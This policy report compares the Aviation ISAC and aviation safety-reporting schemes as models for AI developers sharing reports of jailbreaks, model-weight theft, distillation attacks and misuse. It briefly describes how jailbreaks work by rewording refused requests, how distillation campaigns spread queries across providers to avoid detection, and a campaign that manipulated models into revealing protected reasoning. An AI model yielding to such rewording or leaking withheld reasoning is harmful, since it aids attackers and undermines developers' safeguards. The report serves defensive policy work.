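# The Aviation ISAC as a Model for Sharing Attack Reports Among Competing AI Developers

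## What is an information-sharing centre, and why might AI developers want one?

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is an organisation, usually non-profit and run by its members, that companies in one sector use to exchange reports of threats. Banks, water utilities, electricity companies and airlines all have one. The members often compete with each other, but they face the same attackers. A gang that fails to break into one bank can use the same tools on another, which won't know about the first attempt unless someone shares the information. The first bank has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Writing up an attack takes staff time, the news may reach customers or regulators, and the main beneficiary is a rival that may never share anything in return. An ISAC is meant to reduce these deterrents enough that members report attacks anyway.

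Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the same problem. OpenAI's public report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives an example. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shut down a covert influence operation that its investigators named "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, published a detailed account of an operation on its own platform, which allowed OpenAI's team to link it to the same actor. Without that account, each company might have continued to know only about the activity on its own platform.

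A refusal at one company does not end an operation either. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. Two weeks or so later the same user came back and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) tells the story, along with a detail that limits what any sharing scheme could have done: the operators also worked with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. A warning to other American developers would not have reached those. (The campaign flopped anyway. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had almost no views.)

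### From one centre to many

The idea of an ISAC comes from *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), which President Bill Clinton signed on 22 May 1998. It covered critical infrastructure, meaning the power, telecommunications, banking, transport and water systems that the economy and the government cannot run without. The directive told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of these systems to create a single information sharing and analysis centre. The centre would collect reports from companies, sanitise them, and send them to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. It would also pass government warnings to companies.

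The White House left the design to the private sector and preferred participation to be voluntary. It suggested modelling the centre partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, with technical expertise, good statistics, and no role in regulation or law enforcement. It also recognised that companies would worry about what they gave away. An annex ordered studies of legal liability, of laws that prevented sharing, and of better protection for trade secrets and other confidential business data. The same annex mentions "apparently innocuous information that, in the aggregate, it is unwise to disclose". An AI developer today might have the same concern, since even if each report gives away very little, fifty of them together may reveal the outline of the sender's defences.

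Industry built a separate centre for each sector. The finance centre came first, in October 1999, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a study by the US Congress's auditors. Telecommunications followed in January 2000, electricity and the fire services that October, and information technology in December. By the spring of 2003 there were fifteen, including centres for food, chemicals, water and real estate. Three covered ground transport, but none covered aviation, which got its own ISAC later. The centres formed the National Council of ISACs in 2003 to coordinate their work, and it now has 28 member organisations. The model is still spreading. In July 2026 the council admitted K12 SIX, an exchange for American schools.

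These centres differ in detail, but most share a basic form. Members pay dues, often in tiers that buy different levels of service. Dues do not always cover the costs, and some member-run centres have also received federal money. GAO recorded a $2 million federal grant to the water centre in 2004, partly for round-the-clock operations, and a $2 million Treasury contract with the finance centre. The money pays for analysts who receive members' reports, check them against other sources and send out alerts. Most centres can issue warnings and receive reports at any hour, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*.

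FS-ISAC, the finance centre, does not release a member's name or attribute data to a member without permission. A board of directors sets these confidentiality policies. An alert from the centre describes the threat or vulnerability, rates its severity and recommends solutions. A bank can act on this information without learning which other bank the attackers hit, and this is the main reason the arrangement is possible.

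Alerts and reports often include indicators, which are technical traces that help others spot the same attacker, such as a network address, a file hash (a short fingerprint that identifies a file) or a pattern in how accounts behave. For example, OpenAI's 2025 report describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that, according to other researchers, had also sent phishing messages. Any company that has that address can search its own sign-up records for it without knowing how OpenAI's systems work.

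### What AI developers would have to report

An AI centre would receive reports of four kinds of events, and the methods of older information-sharing centres suit some kinds much better than others.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might reword a refused request for help making a dangerous chemical until the model complies. Some jailbreaks produce nothing worse than a rude joke, and a centre that forwarded every jailbreak would overwhelm its members with reports. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit through which six large developers have had a sharing agreement since March 2025, has proposed a way to sort them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the proposal grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains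 from it, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The proposal borrows from the severity scores that security teams already give to software flaws.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model where the developer cannot monitor or stop its use. In an attempted theft, an intruder might log in with an engineer's stolen password and start copying files to an outside server. Of the four kinds, this is the closest to what existing ISACs handle every day, because it is an intrusion into a company network and leaves the usual traces. It gets less public attention than distillation, the next kind, but the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that distillation is far from the only threat to American AI companies' intellectual property.

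Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a distillation attack when an outsider violates the provider's terms by querying a model on a large scale to train a different model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million such exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single request in such a campaign can look ordinary, but the campaign can be recognised when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow skill.

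This makes distillation the clearest case for pooling reports, since an attacker can spread the requests over several providers so that each sees less repetition. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies deliberately divide their operations among providers and platforms so that no single one detects them, and that Moonshot alone used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which belong to four different developers. The agencies advise American companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic had already done some of this. Some of its attributions relied on partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers.

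The fourth kind is misuse of a model against third parties. In one case OpenAI described in February 2026, a network very likely based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though the evidence came mostly from what the scammers had typed. Much of their use was mundane, such as writing advertising copy, translating between supervisors and staff, and getting help with a website. Another developer would learn little from the wording of such requests, so it would want to know who the users were and how to recognise them.

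The kinds overlap in practice. A scammer may first need a jailbreak, and a distiller may have to get round a safeguard to reach output worth copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing "protected reasoning". This is the internal working that OpenAI withholds from users, and it is especially useful for training a copy.

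### Sharing, reporting and response

That campaign also helps to illustrate the differences between three activities that people often confuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes them, and Johnson (2026) reports the facts of the campaign in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

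Incident response means containing an event and repairing the damage. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI had shut the operation down. It banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that the operators had exploited. All of this happened inside one company and under time pressure, as incident response usually does, though outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies may help.

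Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and it runs in many directions. OpenAI said that the same weakness existed in other companies' models and that it had shared information about the incident with groups including the Forum. It didn't need a legal requirement or a reporting threshold to do so. Companies can also share near misses, suspicions and patterns they only partly understand. Much of the value of sharing comes from such reports, because a warning is most useful before the recipient has an incident of its own.

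In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority of an event that meets a definition in a law, regulation or agreement, within a set period after the event. Information goes only from the company to the authority. If a statute required developers to notify a regulator of any distillation campaign above a certain size, OpenAI's notice about July would be an incident report. Its purpose would be oversight, and it would help other developers only if the regulator passed the substance on to them.

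The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. If taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, members have reason to limit what they say in it. The Forum has an interest here, because the large developers that fund it would carry any reporting duty, and it says in its 2026 slides of the same title that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. Its argument is still sound, and the White House had reached much the same view in 1998, when it proposed a centre with no regulatory or police functions. But the argument does not show that sharing can replace reporting, because members of a voluntary scheme choose what to disclose, and a company with an embarrassing failure has the most reason to say nothing.

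### What the sender stands to lose

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. The first two fears are common to every sector with an ISAC, but the fear of competitive disadvantage is stronger for AI developers because jailbreaks and distillation attacks target the product itself. An exact account of such an attack reveals some of what the model can do, what its safeguards are designed to detect, and where they failed. By contrast, a report on the malware used to break into a bank's network tells other banks almost nothing about how that bank prices its loans.

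A developer will not show its rivals its sensitive internals, which include its model's weights and architecture, training methods, safeguard design, security layout, unreleased capabilities, and customer data. Even a bare timeline can touch on these. From the dates OpenAI published for July, other defenders can learn how fast such a campaign grows, and a careful reader can also work out that four weeks passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. OpenAI also outlined how the operators had worked and listed what it had fixed. But it blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity without publishing technical evidence, and when Johnson asked for more, it declined "for security reasons". The withheld material probably includes the traces that another developer's security team would need to look for the same people.

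Aviation has worked on a version of this problem for longer. Airlines, airports and aircraft makers exchange reports of intrusions through the Aviation ISAC, even though they compete or bargain hard with one another. The comparison is of some practical use because the US government proposed an AI-ISAC in July 2025. Whether the aviation model suits AI developers depends on what one developer can tell another that will protect the recipient without revealing the sender's internals.

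## How does the Aviation ISAC collect, anonymise and pass on intrusion reports?

The Aviation ISAC publishes a fair amount about who belongs and what members receive. It publishes much less about what its analysts do with a report after an airline sends it in and before other members read it, which is the part AI developers would most need to understand. Its operating rules are not public. *Cyber Information Sharing* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, is the best public guide to those steps. It advises governments and companies across the industry on handling such reports, so the Aviation ISAC may do some things differently.

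### Founders, members and money

The Aviation ISAC was formally founded on 10 September 2014, according to its *10-Year Timeline*. Its home page gives the year as 2011, probably counting from the start of an earlier working group on cyber risk. Boeing, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started that group, which ran on Boeing's computer systems for about three years. Faye Francy, the centre's first executive director, put the beginning slightly later. She told Weirauch, in *Lessening the Threat*, that a few companies started looking at the problem in about 2012, after seeing how hard hackers were hitting other sectors.

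The seven founding members were Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace, and five American airlines: Alaska, American, Delta, Southwest and United. The airlines compete for the same passengers, and Boeing and GE sell to all of them. (The timeline counts only six members for 2014. Honeywell is one of them, and American and GE appear among the new members of 2015, so founding the centre and joining it were evidently separate steps.)

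Membership grew to 18 in 2015, 49 in 2018 and 78 in 2019. It barely changed during the pandemic, then reached 132 in 2024, and the centre now reports more than 155 member companies. *Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center (A-ISAC) Overview* (Kirk, 2018) divides the 50 members at the time into 23 airlines, 16 service and supply-chain companies, five airports, three manufacturers, and three providers of in-flight entertainment and satellite links.

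Travel Weekly's *Cybersecurity group is on aviation’s front lines against hackers* reported in 2021 that the centre kept its membership list private. The timeline now names each year's new members, including Ryanair in 2017 and Heathrow in 2023, but outsiders still can't learn which member reported what.

Members pay dues, but the Aviation ISAC tells prospective members only that joining costs less than a third of what they would spend on one more security employee. ICAO became the first "Silver Member" in 2018, which suggests that membership has tiers. The centre also sells sponsorships for its annual summit and, since 2024, has run a partnership programme for security vendors. The share of its budget that comes from vendors is not public.

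Some of the Aviation ISAC's leaders have come from its member companies. Jeffrey Troy, who spent 25 years at the FBI, took charge in October 2016 while on secondment from GE, according to *Jeff Troy*, a BSidesLV conference biography. In 2021 Michael Simmons, Southwest's chief security officer, chaired the board. Airlines therefore sent intrusion reports to a body run by an employee of one of their suppliers and chaired by an executive of one of their rivals.

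### From one airline's inbox to everyone else's

Phishing is among the most common things members report. Suppose that airline staff receive emails that appear to come from Airbus and carry a malicious attachment. This example is based on a real case. On a forum run by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, a contributor wrote that "some A-ISAC members" had blocked emails with a forged Airbus address from a group that researchers call TA2541. Readers learn who the attackers were and how they disguised themselves, but not which companies received the emails.

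The airline's security team blocks the emails and records the sender's address and domain, along with a hash of the attachment. An analyst posts these indicators to the members' portal. Cyware, a security-software company, announced in 2021 that it would supply the centre's sharing platform. Members can use the platform to exchange indicators, malware alerts, notices of software flaws and accounts of incidents, and their systems can send and receive this material automatically. The Aviation ISAC's *2021 Cyber Risk Survey* (2021) counts nineteen companies that had already used automated indicator sharing over the previous year, when the centre had about 80 members.

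Members can also send in questions. Neal Dennis, a specialist at Cyware, told Travel Weekly that some members report odd traffic on their networks to check their suspicions or find out whether anyone else has seen it. This gives them a selfish reason to report early, because an airline that asks about a strange domain may get an answer the same day. Reporting a finished investigation mostly helps others.

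It is not publicly known whether a member can hide its name from the aviation centre's own analysts. The finance centre promises not to name a member without permission, but that promise concerns what other members learn. The aviation centre's staff must at least know who sends most reports, because in 2017 they gave GE Aviation a gold belt as the top sharer and Southwest a silver belt as the most valuable contributor. The awards also show that a company may be happy to be known for sharing a lot, as long as no one can connect it with a particular intrusion.

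Analysts then research the report to confirm that it is accurate, judge how severe the threat is and recommend countermeasures, according to the centre's entry in a directory kept by ISAO, a body for information-sharing organisations. They can also run malware in a test environment. ICAO advises analysts to assess the reliability of the source separately from the credibility of the information, and offers several scoring methods, including the Admiralty Scale that NATO uses. For the false Airbus emails, an analyst might have complete confidence in the airline that sent the hash but much less in its guess that TA2541 was responsible.

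The analysts also add what they know from other sources, which security teams call enrichment. Troy told the U.S. Congress (2018) that the centre does its own hunting for threats, stolen network access and indicators, and Kirk lists intelligence from the dark web among its services. If two other airlines have seen the same domain that week, an incident that seemed isolated may be part of a campaign against the industry.

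Someone then has to remove the sender's identity from the report. ICAO lists de-identification, "if needed", among the procedures that an organisation should write down. Indicators need very little of it, because a domain or a file hash describes the attacker's equipment, and ICAO notes that nobody has to disclose who found them. A report on a software flaw is also fairly easy to anonymise, since other users need to know about the product but not which customer found the flaw.

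A full incident report is much harder to anonymise than an indicator. ICAO recommends that it give the exact time and place, the duration, the sequence of events, the services affected and the financial damage, because more detail makes a report easier to act on, but these details also identify the victim. When attackers hit Seattle-Tacoma International Airport in August 2024, its display boards went dark for a week, and any useful account of that would have identified the airport. The Aviation ISAC has not made public how it balances detail against anonymity. The safest reading is that it can protect the source of an indicator well, but the source of a detailed incident report only sometimes.

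The centre sends out finished warnings through daily posts on its portal, daily and weekly memos, alerts to the industry and longer publications called TERRAs (Tactical Event Rapid Reports). These aren't limited to computer attacks. The first TERRA, in September 2016, was about people pointing lasers at airliners. Staff also contact members about specific alerts and help them to resolve intrusions. It is unclear how long this all takes, and the Aviation ISAC has no public deadline for it. For comparison, Christopher Porter of the security company FireEye told the same 2018 hearing that his team had failed its customers if it couldn't add context within 24 to 48 hours of an attack.

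ICAO asks recipients of a warning to decide whether to trust it, whether it is relevant and whether their organisation can act on it. Another airline might search its mail logs for the domain and find three hits. The centre can strengthen its warning if the airline reports these hits, or withdraw it if the airline finds that the domain belongs to a harmless supplier. ICAO treats this feedback as part of the recipient's job. There are no public figures on how often the Aviation ISAC's members provide it.

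### The Traffic Light Protocol

Before sending a report, the sender gives it a label that limits how far recipients may pass it on. The Aviation ISAC uses the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a standard from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. The current version, 2.0, has five labels, and ICAO explains what they mean for aviation. All the examples in the table are hypothetical except the last.

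| Label | Who may receive the information | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the specific recipients | A flaw in an airline's crew-scheduling software that attackers are already exploiting, which the sender discloses to two people at the software maker |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A warning to an airport that intruders may have reached its baggage system through a contractor |
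| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus "clients" who need to know | A confirmed flaw in check-in kiosks, which an airport may pass on to the company that maintains them |
| TLP:GREEN | The aviation community, and other sectors with similar technology or threats | The domain and file hash from the false Airbus emails |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The Aviation ISAC's 2021 survey, which has the label's older name, TLP:WHITE |

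ICAO recommends a green label for indicators and for descriptions of how attackers work. For software flaws, it recommends red if attackers are already using the flaw, amber if someone has confirmed it, and green if it is only suspected and a patch exists. It gives no recommendation for incident reports, because the right label depends on the incident and on how much time has passed. A sender can start with a strict label and relax it once the danger has fallen.

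Amber allows a report to be shared with a recipient's "clients", which ICAO reads to include not only customers but also the national aviation authority that regulates an airline. Under that reading, a member that wants to keep an embarrassing report from regulators would have to choose amber+strict or red. Whether the Aviation ISAC's own rules follow ICAO on this is not public. An AI centre that adopted the protocol would need to settle the point before anyone sent it a report.

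Strict labels also make information harder to use. A security analyst who receives a red warning about a baggage system is not allowed to tell the engineer who runs that system. ICAO advises recipients to ask the sender for permission to share the warning, or for a version with a lower label. That takes time during an attack, and if a sender labels everything red to be safe, the warnings may not reach the people who could act on them.

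A label cannot technically stop a recipient from forwarding a message. The main deterrent is the prospect of losing access, since ICAO lists unauthorised disclosure, accidental or deliberate, among the things that can end a sharing relationship.

### Meetings, exercises and governments

Analysts are more likely to send a sensitive report to people they have met. ICAO says that trust takes time to build and recommends meeting in person at least once a year. The Aviation ISAC's analysts meet online every two weeks, and its working groups meet online every month and in person every quarter.

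Members host the quarterly meetings, called AvTech Exchanges. The Aviation ISAC's *Upcoming Events* lists American Airlines in Fort Worth and British Airways in London as hosts in 2026, and JetBlue as a host in 2025. Analysts from rival airlines therefore spend working days as guests of each other's security teams. Chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's computer security, discuss recent incidents at their own closed roundtables. Narrower specialists, such as network architects, compliance staff and people who secure products like engines and cabin systems, meet in the working groups.

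In an annual exercise, participants also talk through an invented attack and decide what they would do. The first took place at the 2016 summit. These exercises let companies practise sharing when little is at stake and nobody has a real failure to hide, and learn whom to call and what they are allowed to say.

The centre holds a monthly call open to the wider aviation security community. The Aviation ISAC's *Community Meeting Recordings* explains that it leaves some of these calls unrecorded for security reasons. At the Aviation ISAC's *March Community Call* in 2026, Troy presented a bulletin on Iranian attackers that several ISACs had prepared together.

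The centre also works closely with governments. In October 2019 it signed an agreement with EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that helps coordinate European air traffic. According to EUROCONTROL and A-ISAC's *EUROCONTROL and The Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center (A-ISAC) Enter Cooperative Agreement* (2019), the agreement covers indicators, attackers' methods, good practice and lessons learned, all with TLP labels, and provides for joint exercises. In the United States, Troy testified in 2018 that the centre had one person at the Department of Homeland Security's cyber operations centre and another working daily at an aviation intelligence cell run by the Transportation Security Administration.

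These links are useful when someone claims to have hacked an aircraft. In one such case, the centre shared technical details of its work with members and government agencies, including the FAA and EASA, which regulate aircraft safety. Troy said that none of the flaws the centre or its members had investigated up to then had affected the safety of a flight. Some members are manufacturers with a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, so the agencies' access to the details makes it more credible.

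Even with good contacts, the centre can't compel a victim to share details of an attack. In 2015 attackers disrupted the ground systems that the Polish airline LOT used for flight plans. LOT is not among the members the centre lists for 2014 and 2015. The centre contacted the airline, and the Department of Homeland Security contacted Poland's computer emergency team. Francy believed it was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops working, but she told Weirauch the details were "never fully confirmed".

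### Scattered Spider, summer 2025

A wave of intrusions at airlines in June 2025 shows that much of the sharing takes place outside the centre, and that outsiders can see little of what happens within it. The suspected attackers were Scattered Spider, a loose criminal group with members in the United States and Britain. They usually telephoned a company's IT help desk, pretended to be an employee, and persuaded the staff to register a new device for two-factor authentication. The caller could then use that device to enter the network as the employee. The group then stole data, demanded money, and sometimes encrypted the victim's files.

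Risky Bulletin's *Scattered Spider goes after aviation sector* traces the group's targets in 2025 from British retailers to American ones, then to American insurers and finally to aviation. An aviation-only centre might therefore have had little to report about the group before June. Centres in other sectors had more. Several ISACs, including those for retail, finance and aviation, wrote joint guidance on the group's methods and how to stop them. FS-ISAC says the guidance covers activity up to May 2025 but gives no release date, so it is unclear whether airlines had it before the attackers reached them.

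WestJet, a Canadian airline, had an intrusion in mid-June, and Hawaiian Airlines reported one later that month, according to PhocusWire. WestJet had joined the Aviation ISAC in 2017 and Hawaiian in 2018. On Friday 27 June, Google, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the FBI publicly warned that the hacking group Scattered Spider had turned to aviation. Insurance Journal's *Tech Firms Warn ‘Scattered Spider’ Hacks Are Targeting Aviation Sector* (2025) notes that Google and Palo Alto Networks did not name any victims. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider cyber gang turns fire on aviation sector* reports that analysts at Mandiant, Google's security unit, had by then seen multiple victims in the industry.

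In its warning, the FBI described the help-desk trick and said that airlines' suppliers and contractors could also be at risk. It asked victims to come forward early so that it could "share intelligence across the industry", as Cyber Daily quotes it. Here a police agency was offering to do the same job as the Aviation ISAC.

On 4 July the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* (2025) noted that the group often attacks several companies in one industry within a short period. Warnings are most useful against such attackers, provided they arrive within days. The FBI, CISA and foreign agencies issued their full joint advisory on 29 July (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2025), about six weeks after the WestJet intrusion.

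What the Aviation ISAC sent its members in June is not public. It is also unclear whether WestJet reported its intrusion to the centre, how soon, or with which label. Roughly two weeks passed between the intrusion and the public warnings. If the centre circulated an account of the help-desk calls in that time, other airlines could have tightened their checks before the public heard anything. Otherwise, membership gave them little advantage over reading the news. A source told Axios that Scattered Spider was probably responsible for the WestJet intrusion, but the airline did not comment.

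The public warnings were useful even without details of the victims' networks. An airline that learns how the callers deceive help desks can tell its staff to verify an employee's identity before adding a device.

### Who is left out

The centre can be criticised for reaching only a small part of the industry. Its timeline names only about three dozen airports and airport operators worldwide that had joined by the end of 2024. *Turbulence Ahead* (Ma, 2025) counts nearly 20,000 airports in the United States, though that figure exaggerates the gap because most are small airfields without airline flights. Most of the members named in the timeline are large, but a few, such as Jackson Hole in Wyoming, are fairly small. The centre promotes membership as costing less than a third of an extra hire, which will not persuade an airport that could never afford the hire. A small airport may also have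 nobody with time to read a daily memo.

The centre has tried to widen its reach. Airports Council International, a trade group, works with it to help airports join, and anyone in aviation security can attend the open calls. In *Cyber Landscape*, Thane describes building communities for the centre in the Asia-Pacific region since February 2023. Members may also pass green reports to airports and airlines that do not belong, although this depends on a member making the effort.

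Participation is also uneven among those who could contribute. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) says that the centre's new working group, which is cataloguing ways to attack aircraft, needs more manufacturers to take part. These companies know the most about how their aircraft work, and they may also have the most to lose by discussing weaknesses in them.

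Airlines can also send reports to bodies other than the Aviation ISAC, though an airline in the middle of an attack can't brief them all at once. The Aviation ISAC calls itself the sector's primary channel for cybersecurity communications. A4A, the trade group for major American airlines, lists it alongside the FAA, CISA, the Department of Defense, law enforcement and several other bodies with which its members share information.

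Seattle-Tacoma's ransomware attack shows how an ongoing investigation can delay reports even from a willing member. The airport had joined the ISAC in 2019. Less than four weeks after staff discovered the attack, its managing director, Lance Lyttle, testified that he could give only limited technical detail while the airport and the FBI were still investigating, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). He promised to share the lessons with others in the industry afterwards. He was speaking in public, so the airport may have told the ISAC more in private. Still, a victim that is working with the police and doesn't yet know what the attackers took has good reasons to wait, and the attackers can move on to another airport in the meantime.

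Michael Stephens of Tampa International Airport thought voluntary sharing was the problem. He told Congress in 2018 that sharing in aviation was often reactive and did little to prevent attacks when the information came late. In his written testimony, he asked for mandatory disclosure of any incident above an agreed threshold, including failed intrusions, with rules to keep the reports confidential within the industry. Tampa joined the Aviation ISAC two years later. By contrast, Senator Ted Cruz complained at the 2024 Senate hearing that companies already faced dozens of potentially duplicative reporting requirements. By then, according to AAAE's *SEA's Lance Lyttle Testifies on Aviation Cybersecurity Before Key Senate Committee*, airports and airlines had to report incidents to CISA, and Lyttle asked the government to send timely threat information back.

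## How do aviation's safety-reporting schemes get airlines to disclose their own failures?

People who hold up aviation as a model for AI usually mean older schemes that collect reports of mistakes and near misses, rather than the Aviation ISAC. The FAA runs or funds most of these schemes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared nine safety-critical industries and found that proposals for AI copy the FAA's voluntary schemes more often than those of the FDA, the American drug regulator.

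Aviation's safety-reporting schemes deal with mistakes, such as a pilot mishearing an altitude or a controller letting two aircraft pass too close together, whereas the ISAC deals with attackers. The person who files a safety report is often the one who made the mistake, and they could lose their licence by admitting it. An airline that reports a phishing email to the ISAC has much less to admit.

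### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that the airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

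The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme, but it can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the American pilots' association AOPA, says the FAA recognised that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and provides legal protection for people who report, and NASA keeps the raw reports away from the FAA.

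Intake averaged about 400 reports a month in the early days and now generally exceeds 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports. Pilots at airlines and air-taxi companies sent 4,695 of them, general aviation pilots 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. The rest came from controllers, mechanics, dispatchers, the military and others.

No airline appears on that list. The ASRS avoids the problem of companies' reluctance to disclose their failures by collecting reports from their employees, who have different reasons to fear disclosure.

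### From the form to the public database

Each form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. Two analysts, whom NASA recruits from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read every report within five working days. They check for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality does not cover. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report.

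If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix it. They also combine reports of the same event, so a captain's account and a controller's account are kept in one record.

Only some reports receive full analysis. At this stage an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything ambiguous, which would be impossible if NASA took only anonymous reports. NASA then returns the strip that identifies the reporter, keeps no copy, and destroys the original report. The analysts also delete the airline's name and any details that would reveal the flight, according to NASA (2021). The disadvantage is that nobody can ask the reporter a new question a year later.

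The finished record goes into a public database, which users have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts in fifty years, roughly one for every 280 reports. It cannot make anyone act on an alert, but some recipients do. In 2023 a representative of Los Angeles airport replied to one by promising to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake a closed piece of pavement for one in use. In response to another alert that year, the FAA confirmed that two charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and gave a date for correcting the discrepancy.

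### A limited promise not to punish

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a federal regulation that protects reporters. It bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act on information from other sources. For example, if radar shows that a pilot entered restricted airspace, the FAA can open a case without seeing the pilot's report.

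The pilot can then produce the returned strip as proof of having filed. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
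- The person sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The ten-day deadline matters because a pilot may have to decide whether to file before knowing if anyone else noticed the mistake. Filing is then the safer choice, since a report takes little effort and a pilot who stays silent could lose their licence. Some pilots probably file to protect themselves, but NASA still receives the information. The five-year rule makes the waiver hard to abuse. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but once the FAA has recorded a violation, it can penalise them for another within five years.

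The protection falls short of full immunity. The waiver of penalties is FAA policy, not law, although the bar on using reports is a regulation. The waiver also covers only FAA penalties, so a pilot who fears an employer needs other protection. However, the FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### What the airlines themselves hand over

Other schemes collect reports and data through the airlines. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees of participating airlines report safety problems under an arrangement involving the FAA and, according to Wei and Heim, labour unions. Airlines can forward these reports to NASA. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023) widened the reports' protection from public disclosure.

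Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline also analyses data recorded by its aircraft, such as speeds and descent rates. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, a rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme against the airline or its staff, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA aggregate data for monitoring trends. Under a separate voluntary disclosure programme, the FAA offers companies incentives to report and correct their own violations of its rules.

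Each airline's data covers only its own flights. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to pool the data. According to ASIAS, seven airlines signed up at the start and more than 220 operators have now joined, including some that fly helicopters and private aircraft.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the data. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), from the business aviation trade group NBAA, calls MITRE a trusted third party. Each airline still owns what it submits, and no other member can access it directly. MITRE removes identifying details and combines the flight recordings with crews' reports, radar and weather data, so an analyst can see what the aircraft did and what the crew thought was happening.

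Each member sees how its own operations compare with a de-identified average for the group. An airline with twice the usual rate of fast, steep approaches at one airport would learn that it has a problem, but not whether a particular rival does better. Smaller operators have a further reason to join because, as NBAA points out, many fly too little to judge their risks accurately from their own data.

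ASIAS allows its information to be used only for finding, monitoring and reducing safety problems that affect the whole system, never for punishment. Read literally, this also rules out competitive use, such as advertising a better safety record than a rival's. MITRE must also have no commercial interest in the data.

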